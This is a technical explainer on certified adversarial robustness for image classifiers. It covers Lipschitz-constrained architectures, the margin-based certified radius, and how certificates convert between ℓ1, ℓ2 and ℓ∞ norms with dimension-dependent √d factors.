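# Norm mismatch and dimension factors in robustness certificates built into network architectures

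## What does a by-construction robustness certificate guarantee?

An image classifier takes a list of d numbers, typically pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and returns one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to flip the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the study of these perturbations to two research groups that discovered them independently in 2013 and 2014, and notes that for many trained networks they can be too small to see on a display.

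A robustness certificate is a proof, for one particular input, that no perturbation below a stated size can change the prediction. Most ways of making networks robust do not supply one. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed examples, often helps in practice but gives no guarantee against untried attacks. Verification programs can supply a proof after training, but complete verification of an ordinary network is NP-complete and becomes impractical as networks grow. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. By-construction certificates rely on an architecture that limits how fast the scores can change, so computing one takes a single forward pass.

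All of this presupposes a way to say how large a perturbation is.

### Norms and the shapes of their balls

The field mostly uses three measures of size. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest absolute entry. All three are ℓp norms, defined by ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δi|^p)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit as p grows.

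The perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 0.7, an ℓ2 norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4. For (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), the norms are 0.9, about 0.52, and 0.3. The second perturbation is larger in ℓ1 and ℓ2 but smaller in ℓ∞, so which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm.

The perturbations of size at most ε form a ball whose shape depends on the norm. In the plane, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. In three dimensions, they are an octahedron, a solid sphere and a cube. For the same ε, the diamond lies inside the disc, and the disc lies inside the square.

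In d dimensions, the ℓ1 ball of radius ε has 2d corners, where one coordinate changes by ε and the rest stay fixed. The ℓ∞ ball has 2^d corners, where every coordinate changes by ε. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore lets all the pixel values in an image shift by up to eight grey levels at once. The ℓ2 ball allows a large change to a few pixels or a faint change to all of them, as long as the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most ε.

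A corner of the square is about 1.4 times as far from the centre as the middle of a side. In d dimensions the ratio is √d, which is why input dimension matters so much when a certificate has to serve for a norm other than its own. These are the values for the usual benchmarks:

| Dataset | Input | d | √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 × 28, one channel | 784 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 32 × 32, three channels | 3,072 | 55.4 |
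| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64, three channels | 12,288 | 110.9 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 224 × 224, three channels | 150,528 | 388 |

A norm together with a radius ε fixes a threat model: the set of changes against which the classifier must keep its prediction.

### From scores to a certified radius

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, define the robust radius of an input as the distance, in a given norm, to the nearest point that the network classifies differently. They note that computing it exactly is NP-hard for standard networks. A certified radius is any proven lower bound on the robust radius, so it can be smaller. If an image's certified radius is 0.1, an attack at distance 0.11 may or may not exist.

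A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that if the model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The standard metric, certified accuracy, therefore counts a test input only if the network classifies it correctly and certifies it at the stated radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) follows the same convention in its formula, which sets the radius of a misclassified input to zero.

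Two quantities determine the radius. One is the Lipschitz constant, which caps how much the scores can move. A score function F is L-Lipschitz in ℓp if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖p ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖p.

For a function of one variable, L is the steepest slope anywhere on the graph. The other quantity is the margin m(x), the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the margin is large and the scores can change only slowly, the input has to move some distance before another class can score highest.

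The proof takes a few lines. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give it in roughly this form. Suppose class y wins at x, let j be any rival, and let Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the change in the scores. The lead of y over j changes by Δy − Δj. That is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Hölder's inequality bounds an inner product by the ℓp norm of one vector times the ℓq norm of the other, where q is the dual exponent, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. A vector with one 1 and one −1 has ℓq norm 2^(1/q), so

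|Δy − Δj| ≤ 2^(1/q) · ‖Δ‖p ≤ 2^(1/q) · L · ‖δ‖p.

The lead was at least m(x) before the perturbation. It stays positive, and the prediction stays put, whenever

‖δ‖p < m(x) / (2^(1/q) · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. It equals m/(√2·L) for ℓ2, where the dual exponent is 2; m/(2L) for ℓ∞, where the dual exponent is 1; and m/L for ℓ1, where the dual exponent is infinite.

The constants measure how much a perturbation can shrink the gap between the winning score and a rival score. Suppose L = 1 and the perturbation has size ε, so the scores move by at most ε in the chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any score, so the winning score can fall by ε while a rival rises by ε, and the gap shrinks by up to 2ε. In ℓ2, the squares of the two changes can sum to at most ε², so the worst case is a change of ε/√2 in each score, which shrinks the gap by √2·ε. In ℓ1, the sizes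 of the two changes can sum to at most ε, so the gap shrinks by at most ε.

The scores share a single budget only when one network produces them all. Li and colleagues prove the general bound in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) and also consider an earlier design with a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class. In that design, each score can move by the full ε independently, even in ℓ2, so certification requires a margin above 2ε instead of √2·ε.

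For example, if a network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 returns the scores 0.75, 0.47 and 0.10, the margin is 0.28 and the certified radius is r2 = 0.28/√2 ≈ 0.198. This is larger than the customary CIFAR-10 test radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141 but smaller than the next one, 72/255 ≈ 0.282. If a different network, 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, returned the same scores, its certified radius would be r∞ = 0.28/2 = 0.14, which allows every pixel to change by up to about 36 grey levels. The smaller radius is not a weaker guarantee, because the two radii apply to different networks and describe balls in different norms.

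A margin alone does not measure robustness, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-56 classifies the image with a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

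The architecture fixes L, but training has to produce the margin, usually through a loss that penalises any correct prediction whose margin is below a target. A 1-Lipschitz network trained without such a loss still has valid certificates, but their radii are close to zero.

### Why the layers must share a norm

We can obtain L for a deep network from bounds on its individual layers. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of a and the next by at most a factor of b, the two together stretch them by at most a factor of ab. A stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz, whatever its depth.

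The same rule applies to ordinary networks but is of little use there. The layers of a trained network typically have constants above 1, and the product of these constants overestimates L, which shrinks the certified radius. Fixing every constant at 1 in advance avoids this problem.

The argument works only if the same norm measures one layer's output and the next layer's input. Consider a layer that sends the pair (a, b) to ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). It preserves Euclidean length, so it is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. But it sends (0.1, 0.1) to (0.141, 0), which increases the ℓ∞ norm by a factor of √2. For ten such layers, the product rule gives an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound of 32, even though the ten layers together return the original input, because applying the layer twice undoes it.

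A layer can also be 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ but not in ℓ2. The layer that sends (a, b) to (a, a) never increases the ℓ∞ norm, but it sends (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), which increases the ℓ2 norm by a factor of √2. A weight matrix is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 exactly when its largest singular value is at most 1, and in ℓ∞ exactly when the absolute values of the entries in each row sum to at most 1. A designer has to pick one condition and apply it throughout the network. The norm in which the design controls the Lipschitz constant is called the architecture's native norm.

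The guarantee can fail in practice because the theorem concerns real numbers, while the deployed certifier runs in floating-point arithmetic and may rely on an estimate of L. The power method, a common way to estimate L, approaches the true constant from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Tobler and co-workers, cited in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, formally verified a certifier and in doing so found exploitable flaws in an existing implementation. In one demonstration, that implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

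### ℓ2-Lipschitz networks

The most developed family has ℓ2 as its native norm, and its basic component is the orthogonal matrix: a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I. For any vector v,

‖Qv‖2² = vᵀQᵀQv = vᵀv = ‖v‖2².

Multiplying by Q preserves every Euclidean distance, and so does adding a bias, because it shifts all points equally. The layer's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is therefore exactly 1.

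Convolutions, the standard layers for images, are linear maps too, but making each small kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter's *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) solves this by moving the convolution into the frequency domain, where it becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. Each matrix is then made orthogonal with the formula (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A is skew-Hermitian (the complex counterpart of a matrix that equals minus its own transpose). Other designs use nearly orthogonal layers, rescaled so that no singular value exceeds 1.

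A network needs a nonlinear function, the activation, between its linear layers. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. It is 1-Lipschitz, but it erases differences between negative inputs, and those losses accumulate with depth. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018). It divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so it preserves the vector's norm. The most common version, MaxMin, uses groups of two and returns the larger and the smaller value of each pair.

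The current example is LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, introduced in January 2026 and scaled to between one and two billion parameters. Its block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

and each ingredient is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 for a reason that takes one line:

- R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each image position.
- S shifts some of the channels by one position, wrapping around at the edges. It only moves entries from place to place, so it preserves the norm.
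- p and b are learned constants, which cancel when one subtracts two outputs.
- σ takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the rest alone. The absolute values of two numbers are never further apart than the numbers themselves.

A final pooling step replaces each channel by its ℓ2 norm over all positions, which by the triangle inequality cannot increase distances either.

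The shift takes the place of a convolution, and Hu and colleagues prove that there are few alternatives. A single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves the ℓ2 norm only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, up to sign. Standard dot-product attention, the mixing mechanism of transformers, would not work either, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Training uses a truncated series to update R and M along the set of orthogonal matrices, and once per epoch it pulls them back onto that set to remove the accumulated error. The paper states that its certificates cover only ℓ2 perturbations.

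### ℓ∞-distance networks and SortNet

The second family gives up the weighted sum that defines an ordinary neuron. Zhang and colleagues replaced it in 2021 with a distance:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

where w is a learned vector and b a learned bias. The neuron finds the coordinate in which the input differs most from w and outputs the size of that difference plus the bias. For x = (0.2, 0.9), w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0, the output is 0.4. The formula is already nonlinear, so the network needs no activation. At the last layer the class scores are the negatives of the outputs, because a small distance signals a good match.

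By the triangle inequality, moving x by some ℓ∞ distance changes its distance to w by at most that amount, so every neuron is 1-Lipschitz. Using the ℓ∞ norm extends this bound to a layer of any width, because the norm of the change in the layer's output is the largest change in any one neuron's output, which is at most ‖x − x′‖∞. The whole network is therefore also 1-Lipschitz, and the margin certificate gives r∞ = m/2.

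The same construction fails with Euclidean distance. A neuron that computes ‖x − w‖2 is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, but a layer with k identical copies of it may not be. If the input moves by 0.1, each copy's output can change by up to 0.1, so the layer's output can move by up to 0.1·√k in ℓ2. The 2021 paper notes that 1-Lipschitz neurons form a 1-Lipschitz layer in this way only under the infinity norm.

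SortNet generalises the design. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, define its neuron as

u(x) = wᵀ sort(σ(x + b)), with ‖w‖1 ≤ 1.

Here b is a vector of biases, σ is a 1-Lipschitz function applied to each entry, and sort arranges the results from largest to smallest. Suppose each entry of x changes by at most ε. Adding b does not affect the size of these changes, and σ cannot increase it. Sorting preserves the bound, because the k-th largest of a set of numbers changes by at most ε if each number does. The neuron then takes a weighted sum of the sorted entries. The absolute values of the weights total at most 1, so the output also changes by at most ε. The neuron is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞.

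If w puts all its weight on the first entry and σ is the absolute value, the neuron returns the largest |xi + bi|, which is the ℓ∞ distance from x to −b. The ℓ∞-distance network is therefore a special case. On any bounded set of inputs, GroupSort networks with ℓ∞-bounded weights are also a special case. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm, so the constraint on the weights determines whether a sorting network is native to ℓ2 or to ℓ∞. The extra generality was meant to add expressive power, which networks of row-bounded matrices and ordinary activations lack in ℓ∞.

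Fully sorting every layer takes a lot of computation, so the practical SortNet uses weights proportional to 1, ρ, ρ², …, for a fixed ρ between 0 and 1. With those weights, training can estimate the output by randomly dropping entries and taking the maximum of the rest. Setting ρ = 0 recovers the plain maximum. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the certificate is the margin formula alone. For Tiny-ImageNet and for ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64, where d is 12,288, the network ends in a small conventional classifier, which requires a separate bounding procedure to certify.

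### What the dual norm bounds

There is another way to describe a Lipschitz constant, by looking at gradients. Let g be the gradient of one score at x, the vector of its slopes in each coordinate. A small perturbation δ changes the score by approximately g · δ, and Hölder's inequality gives

|g · δ| ≤ ‖g‖q · ‖δ‖p.

Some δ always attains this bound. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. A score's Lipschitz constant in ℓp is the largest dual norm of its gradient over all inputs. ℓ2 is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other.

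For each norm, some perturbation attains the bound. With an ℓ∞ budget ε, the most damaging step moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its slope, which changes the score by ε·‖g‖1. With an ℓ2 budget, it follows the gradient, for a change of ε·‖g‖2. With an ℓ1 budget, it puts the whole budget on the steepest coordinate, for a change of ε·‖g‖∞. If the gradient is the vector from the beginning, (0.3, −0.4, 0), a budget of 0.1 can change the score by up to 0.07 in ℓ∞, 0.05 in ℓ2 and 0.04 in ℓ1.

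The gradient of every score has ℓ2 norm at most 1 in an ℓ2-Lipschitz network and ℓ1 norm at most 1 in an ℓ∞-distance network. For a single ℓ∞-distance neuron, the ℓ1 bound holds because the output depends on only one coordinate at almost every input, so the gradient has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. An orthogonal layer doesn't enforce this sparsity, so its gradients can spread over all d coordinates and have an ℓ1 norm above 1.

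## How does a certificate in one norm convert to another?

A certified radius in one norm implies a certified radius in every other norm, because a ball in one norm always contains a smaller ball in any other. The converted radius is the radius of the largest ball in the new norm that fits inside the certified ball. Calculating it requires only the original radius and the number of coordinates, so the method works for any classifier.

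### The inequalities behind √d

For every vector δ with d coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

Both bounds follow from the sum of squares δ1² + … + δd², which equals ‖δ‖₂². The entry with the largest absolute value contributes ‖δ‖∞² and no term is negative, so the sum is at least ‖δ‖∞². Each of the d terms is at most ‖δ‖∞², so the sum is at most d·‖δ‖∞². Taking square roots gives ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d·‖δ‖∞.

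The left half is an equality when at most one entry is nonzero, for example when a single pixel value changes. The right half is an equality when all entries have the same absolute value, for example when every pixel value rises or falls by the same amount.

If an input has a certified ℓ2 radius r2, any perturbation with ‖δ‖∞ < r2/√d has ‖δ‖2 < r2, so it cannot change the prediction. The input therefore also has a certified ℓ∞ radius of r2/√d. Conversely, if an input has a certified ℓ∞ radius r∞, any perturbation with ‖δ‖2 < r∞ also has ‖δ‖∞ < r∞, so r∞ is also a valid ℓ2 radius.

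The CIFAR-10 image with r2 ≈ 0.198 in the earlier example thus gets r∞ ≈ 0.198/55.4 ≈ 0.0036, just under one grey level. The same conversion, run in reverse, gives the ℓ2 radius needed to certify a target ℓ∞ radius. For CIFAR-10, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) lists a required ℓ2 radius of 0.4347 for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and 1.739 for 8/255.

These factors are the best possible if only the radius is known. A cube with half-side larger than r2/√d has corners outside the certified ℓ2 ball, and a Euclidean ball with radius larger than r∞ extends past the faces of the certified cube. A particular network may still be robust beyond the converted radius, depending on its gradients. For randomized smoothing, *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that certifying in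 ℓ2 and dividing by √d is almost optimal. The theorem concerns noise that must work for every possible base classifier, so it does not determine how much certified radius a particular by-construction network loses in the conversion.

### The general rule

The same argument covers any two ℓp norms. When p < q,

‖δ‖q ≤ ‖δ‖p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖δ‖q.

For the left half, we can scale δ so that ‖δ‖p = 1. Every |δi| is then at most 1, so |δi|^q ≤ |δi|^p, and the q-th powers sum to at most 1. The right half follows from the power-mean inequality, by which the average of the |δi|^p, raised to the power 1/p, is at most the average of the |δi|^q, raised to the power 1/q. Moving the factors of 1/d to one side leaves d^(1/p − 1/q).

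A radius in ℓp therefore becomes a radius in ℓq after division by d^(1/p − 1/q) when q > p, and carries over unchanged when q < p. For the three usual norms:

| Certified radius | Implied ℓ1 radius | Implied ℓ2 radius | Implied ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | r1 | r1/√d | r1/d |
| r2 | r2 | r2 | r2/√d |
| r∞ | r∞ | r∞ | r∞ |

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) uses this rule to compare methods with different native norms. Its appendix gives the factor as d^(1/p − 1/q) without stating that the radius should be divided by it. Multiplying instead would overstate a CIFAR-10 radius converted from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ by a factor of 3,072.

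Converting a certificate from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ through ℓ2 divides the radius by √d twice, which gives the same result as converting directly and dividing by d. Converting an ℓ2 radius r2 to ℓ∞ and back leaves only r2/√d, because the second conversion cannot recover the part of the certified region lost in the first.

In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) converted an ℓ1 certificate to ℓ2 to explain why they did not compare their networks with an earlier ℓ1 method. That method's deterministic certificates had an ℓ1 radius of 4, enough to cover four pixel values changing from black to white. Dividing by √3,072 gives an ℓ2 radius of about 0.072, about half of the customary 36/255 ≈ 0.141. The limiting case is a perturbation that spreads the ℓ1 budget of 4 evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, changing each by a third of a grey level.

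The inequality printed in that appendix is

‖x‖1/√d ≤ ‖x‖2 ≤ √d · ‖x‖1.

The right half is true but looser than necessary, since ‖x‖2 ≤ ‖x‖1 holds without any factor. The calculation uses only the left half, so the 0.072 is unaffected. But someone who used the right half to convert from ℓ2 to ℓ1 would divide by √d unnecessarily, reducing a radius of 0.141 to 0.0025.

### Why an unchanged number can be a weak guarantee

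An ℓ∞ certificate keeps the same radius when converted to any other norm in the table, but that radius is a much weaker guarantee in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. For example, 8/255 is a standard ℓ∞ target on CIFAR-10. As an ℓ2 radius, 8/255 ≈ 0.031 is less than a quarter of 36/255, the smallest ℓ2 radius in common use.

The converted ℓ2 certificate excludes some perturbations that the original ℓ∞ certificate covers. For example, changing two pixel values by 7 grey levels each gives an ℓ∞ norm of 7/255, which is inside the original certificate, but an ℓ2 norm of about 9.9/255, which is outside the converted one. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values can reach an ℓ2 norm of 1.739 without leaving the ℓ∞ ball, while the converted ball has a radius of 0.031.

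Volumes show how little of the original set remains. The formula for a Euclidean ball, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives it, is

V = π^(d/2) / Γ(1 + d/2) · r^d,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The ℓ∞ ball of radius r is a cube with side 2r, so its volume is (2r)^d. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the certified set that survives a conversion. The table includes the opposite direction too, where a cube with half-side r/√d sits inside a ball of radius r.

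| d | From ℓ∞ to ℓ2: share of the cube kept | From ℓ2 to ℓ∞: share of the ball kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.637 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0040 |
| 784 (MNIST) | about 10^−889 | about 10^−245 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | about 10^−4390 | about 10^−966 |

In two dimensions, converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2, which leaves the radius unchanged, keeps a larger share of the certified volume than converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. By ten dimensions the order has reversed, and at image size the ℓ∞ certificate keeps a far smaller share of its volume than the ℓ2 certificate does.

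*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula to derive the radius at which an ℓ2 ball has the same volume as a given cube. For large d, this radius is about √(2/(πe)) · √d ≈ 0.484·√d times the ℓ∞ radius. On CIFAR-10 that is a factor of about 27, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03 has the same volume as an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.8, but an ℓ∞ certificate of 0.03 converts to an ℓ2 certificate of only 0.03.

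An ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ2 ball of equal volume hardly overlap in high dimensions. A random point in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has coordinates whose squares average ε²/3, so its ℓ2 norm is close to 0.577·ε·√d. The ℓ2 ball of equal volume has a radius of about 0.484·ε·√d. As d grows, the random point's norm varies less relative to its typical value, and Araujo and colleagues prove that the fraction of the ℓ∞ ball inside the ℓ2 ball tends to zero.

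They conclude from this that a defence against ℓ∞ attacks offers almost no protection in ℓ2, but their own measurements show some protection. A CIFAR-10 network that they trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 37% accuracy under attacks from an ℓ2 ball of equal volume, while an undefended network fell to 0%. Attackers do not draw perturbations at random from a ball, so its volume is a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds. The volumes do measure how much of the certified region remains after conversion.

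*Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) reports on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained to be provably robust in ℓ∞. The proven upper bounds on their error under ℓ2 perturbations exceeded 99%, although attacks failed to find adversarial perturbations for many points.

### Converting once, at the input

The factor √d is the whole cost only if the conversion takes place at the input. Converting at every layer can cost vastly more.

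The ℓ∞ operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an ℓ∞ distance, and it equals the largest row sum of absolute values. Each row of an orthogonal n × n matrix has Euclidean length 1, so its absolute values sum to at most √n. The sum reaches √n when every entry is 1/√n or −1/√n. A Hadamard matrix has entries of 1 and −1 and mutually orthogonal rows, so dividing an n × n Hadamard matrix by √n gives an orthogonal matrix of this form. The sum-and-difference layer from the earlier example is the 2 × 2 case. Placing four copies of a Hadamard matrix in a two-by-two block and reversing the signs in the bottom-right copy produces one of twice the size, so examples exist for every power of two.

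For k such layers, each of width n, multiplying the layers' ℓ∞ bounds gives n^(k/2). For ten layers of width 1,024, that is 32^10, or about 10^15, and a certificate divided by this number is too small to be useful. Multiplying the ℓ2 bounds of the same ten layers gives 1, and converting once at the input then introduces a factor of √d, regardless of the network's depth or width.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) calls a function K-Lipschitz from ℓp to ℓq if K bounds the ratio of its output change, measured in ℓq, to its input change, measured in ℓp. In these terms, an ℓ∞ certificate for an ℓ2-Lipschitz network needs one step from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, and every later step stays in ℓ2.

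The factor lost in that single step may be less than √d if the first layer is not orthogonal. For a first layer with matrix A, the factor is the largest Euclidean length of Aδ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 1, known as the ∞→2 operator norm of A. It is √d if A is orthogonal and 1 if A passes on only one coordinate. The maximum always occurs at a corner of the cube ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 1, but there are 2^d corners to check. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) bounds the squared norm with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. The program's value is at most π/2 times the true value, so the bound on the norm itself is at most about 25% too large.

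Converting the finished radius gives a larger certificate than converting the Lipschitz constant. If a network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, its constant from ℓ∞ to ℓ∞ is at most √d, and the ℓ∞ margin formula then gives a radius of m/(2√d) for margin m. Converting the ℓ2 radius m/√2 gives m/(√2·√d), which is larger by a factor of √2 because the ℓ2 margin formula divides by √2 and the ℓ∞ formula divides by 2.

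### Boxes with unequal sides

Real input limits need not be the same for every coordinate. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe such a box by a diagonal matrix D with positive entries, where coordinate i may change by at most Dii. For a scalar function f with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L and a box centred at x, their simplest bound is

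f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + L · ‖D‖F.

Here ‖D‖F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When D is diagonal, this is the distance from the centre of the box to its corners. If each coordinate can change by up to ε, then D = εI and ‖D‖F = ε·√d, which is the familiar conversion.

The bound becomes a certificate when f is a rival's score minus the winning score. The winner leads that rival by at least m at x, so f(x) ≤ −m. For a network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the difference of two scores has Lipschitz constant √2, so the prediction holds throughout the box if √2·‖D‖F < m. This is equivalent to ‖D‖F < r2, which means that the corners of the box lie inside the certified ball. If only 100 coordinates may change by ε and the rest by a negligible amount, ‖D‖F is close to 10ε, whatever the size of the image.

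Entesari and Fazlyab chose this route because their tools estimate ℓ2 constants and a direct ℓ∞ bound would require ℓ∞ constants. For smooth networks they also state a sharper bound that uses the gradient at the centre:

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ‖D∇f(x)‖1 + (L′/2) · ‖D‖F²,

where L′ is the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The gradient term is already in the right dual norm, so it needs no conversion. The dimension enters through the last term, which equals L′·ε²·d/2 when D = εI. That term has the larger power of d but also the larger power of ε, so the bound helps most on small boxes. It does not apply to networks built from sorting or absolute values, because their gradients jump.

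### Pixel ranges, normalisation and resolution

A certified radius depends on the scale of the pixel values. The usual ℓ∞ target of 8/255 assumes values between 0 and 1, and becomes 8 if they run from 0 to 255. This change of range multiplies the radii in all three norms by 255, so the conversion factors stay the same. The habit of writing ℓ2 radii as fractions of 255 can wrongly suggest that every pixel value may change by that many grey levels at once. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows one pixel value to change by 36 grey levels if no others change, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 0.65 of a level each.

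Input normalisation changes the scale of a certified radius, which is easy to miss. Many image pipelines subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation σ, which is usually well below 1. Dividing by 0.25 makes every perturbation four times as large, so a radius of 0.2 on normalised inputs is a radius of 0.05 in pixel units. When the channels have different values of σ, multiplying the radius by the smallest one always gives a valid radius in pixel units. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, matched an earlier method's preprocessing for one comparison and warned that the resulting CIFAR-10 radii were not comparable to those elsewhere in their paper.

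When channels have different standard deviations, using the box matrix to convert an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ lowers the ℓ2 radius required. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and every raw CIFAR-10 pixel value may change by up to 8/255. In normalised units, the corners of the box are 7.25 from its centre, so the ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 7.25. Using the smallest standard deviation for all three channels would raise this to 8.69, which is 20% larger than necessary.

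Increasing an image's resolution increases d but need not change the converted ℓ∞ radius. Replacing each pixel with an s × s block of copies multiplies √d by s. Copying a perturbation in the same way multiplies its ℓ2 norm by s and leaves its ℓ∞ norm unchanged. A classifier can average each block and then apply the low-resolution network. Averaging shrinks the ℓ2 norm of any perturbation by at least a factor of s, so the certified ℓ2 radius grows by a factor of s. Dividing it by the larger √d gives the same ℓ∞ radius as before.

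Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for randomized smoothing: doubling the height and width of the images allows a classifier with twice the certified ℓ2 radius. An ℓ2 radius is therefore hard to interpret without the image size. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 multiplies √d by 7, so a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 and a radius of 0.99 on full-size ImageNet both convert to about 0.65 of a grey level.

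But exact copying is a special case. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also finds that extra resolution can offset the dimension penalty when datasets differ only in scale, but calls this "an artificial scenario". A real high-resolution photograph contains detail that its small version lacks, and a classifier that relies on this detail cannot remove it by averaging.

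## Is the √d loss real or an artefact of the conversion?

The CIFAR-10 image in the earlier example has a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.198, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of just under one grey level. The proof guarantees robustness only up to that radius, so the network may or may not withstand a change of two grey levels.

If the ℓ2 radius is exact, a misclassified image lies just beyond an ℓ2 distance of 0.198. The true ℓ∞ radius is then at least 0.198/√d, by the conversion, and at most 0.198, because the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10 these bounds differ by a factor of 55. If the true radius is near the lower bound, the network is fragile in ℓ∞ and no proof can certify a much larger one, but if it is near the upper bound, the network is robust and the conversion greatly underestimates the radius.

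### How many coordinates matter

Let h(x) be the winning score minus a rival's score, and let g be the gradient of h at x. The prediction changes when h falls below zero. By the dual-norm bounds, a step of size ε can lower h by about ε·‖g‖2 under an ℓ2 budget and ε·‖g‖1 under an ℓ∞ budget. For a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere, so the distances to the boundary are exactly h/‖g‖2 and h/‖g‖1. The first is larger than the second by a factor of ‖g‖1/‖g‖2, and the square of that factor is the effective number of coordinates:

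n = (‖g‖1 / ‖g‖2)².

If k entries of g have the same nonzero absolute value and the rest are zero, then n = k. For g = (3, 4, 0), the ℓ1 norm is 7 and the ℓ2 norm is 5, so n = 49/25 = 1.96, slightly less than 2 because the two nonzero entries differ.

The real loss in going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ is √n, but the conversion always divides by √d. The converted radius is therefore too small by a factor of √(d/n). On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072:

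| Shape of the gradient | n | Real loss, √n | Converted radius too small by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nonzero entry | 1 | 1 | 55.4 |
| 100 equal entries, the rest zero | 100 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Entries like draws from a Laplace distribution | d/2 = 1,536 | 39.2 | 1.41 |
| Entries like draws from a Gaussian | 2d/π ≈ 1,956 | 44.2 | 1.25 |
| All entries equal in size | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1 |

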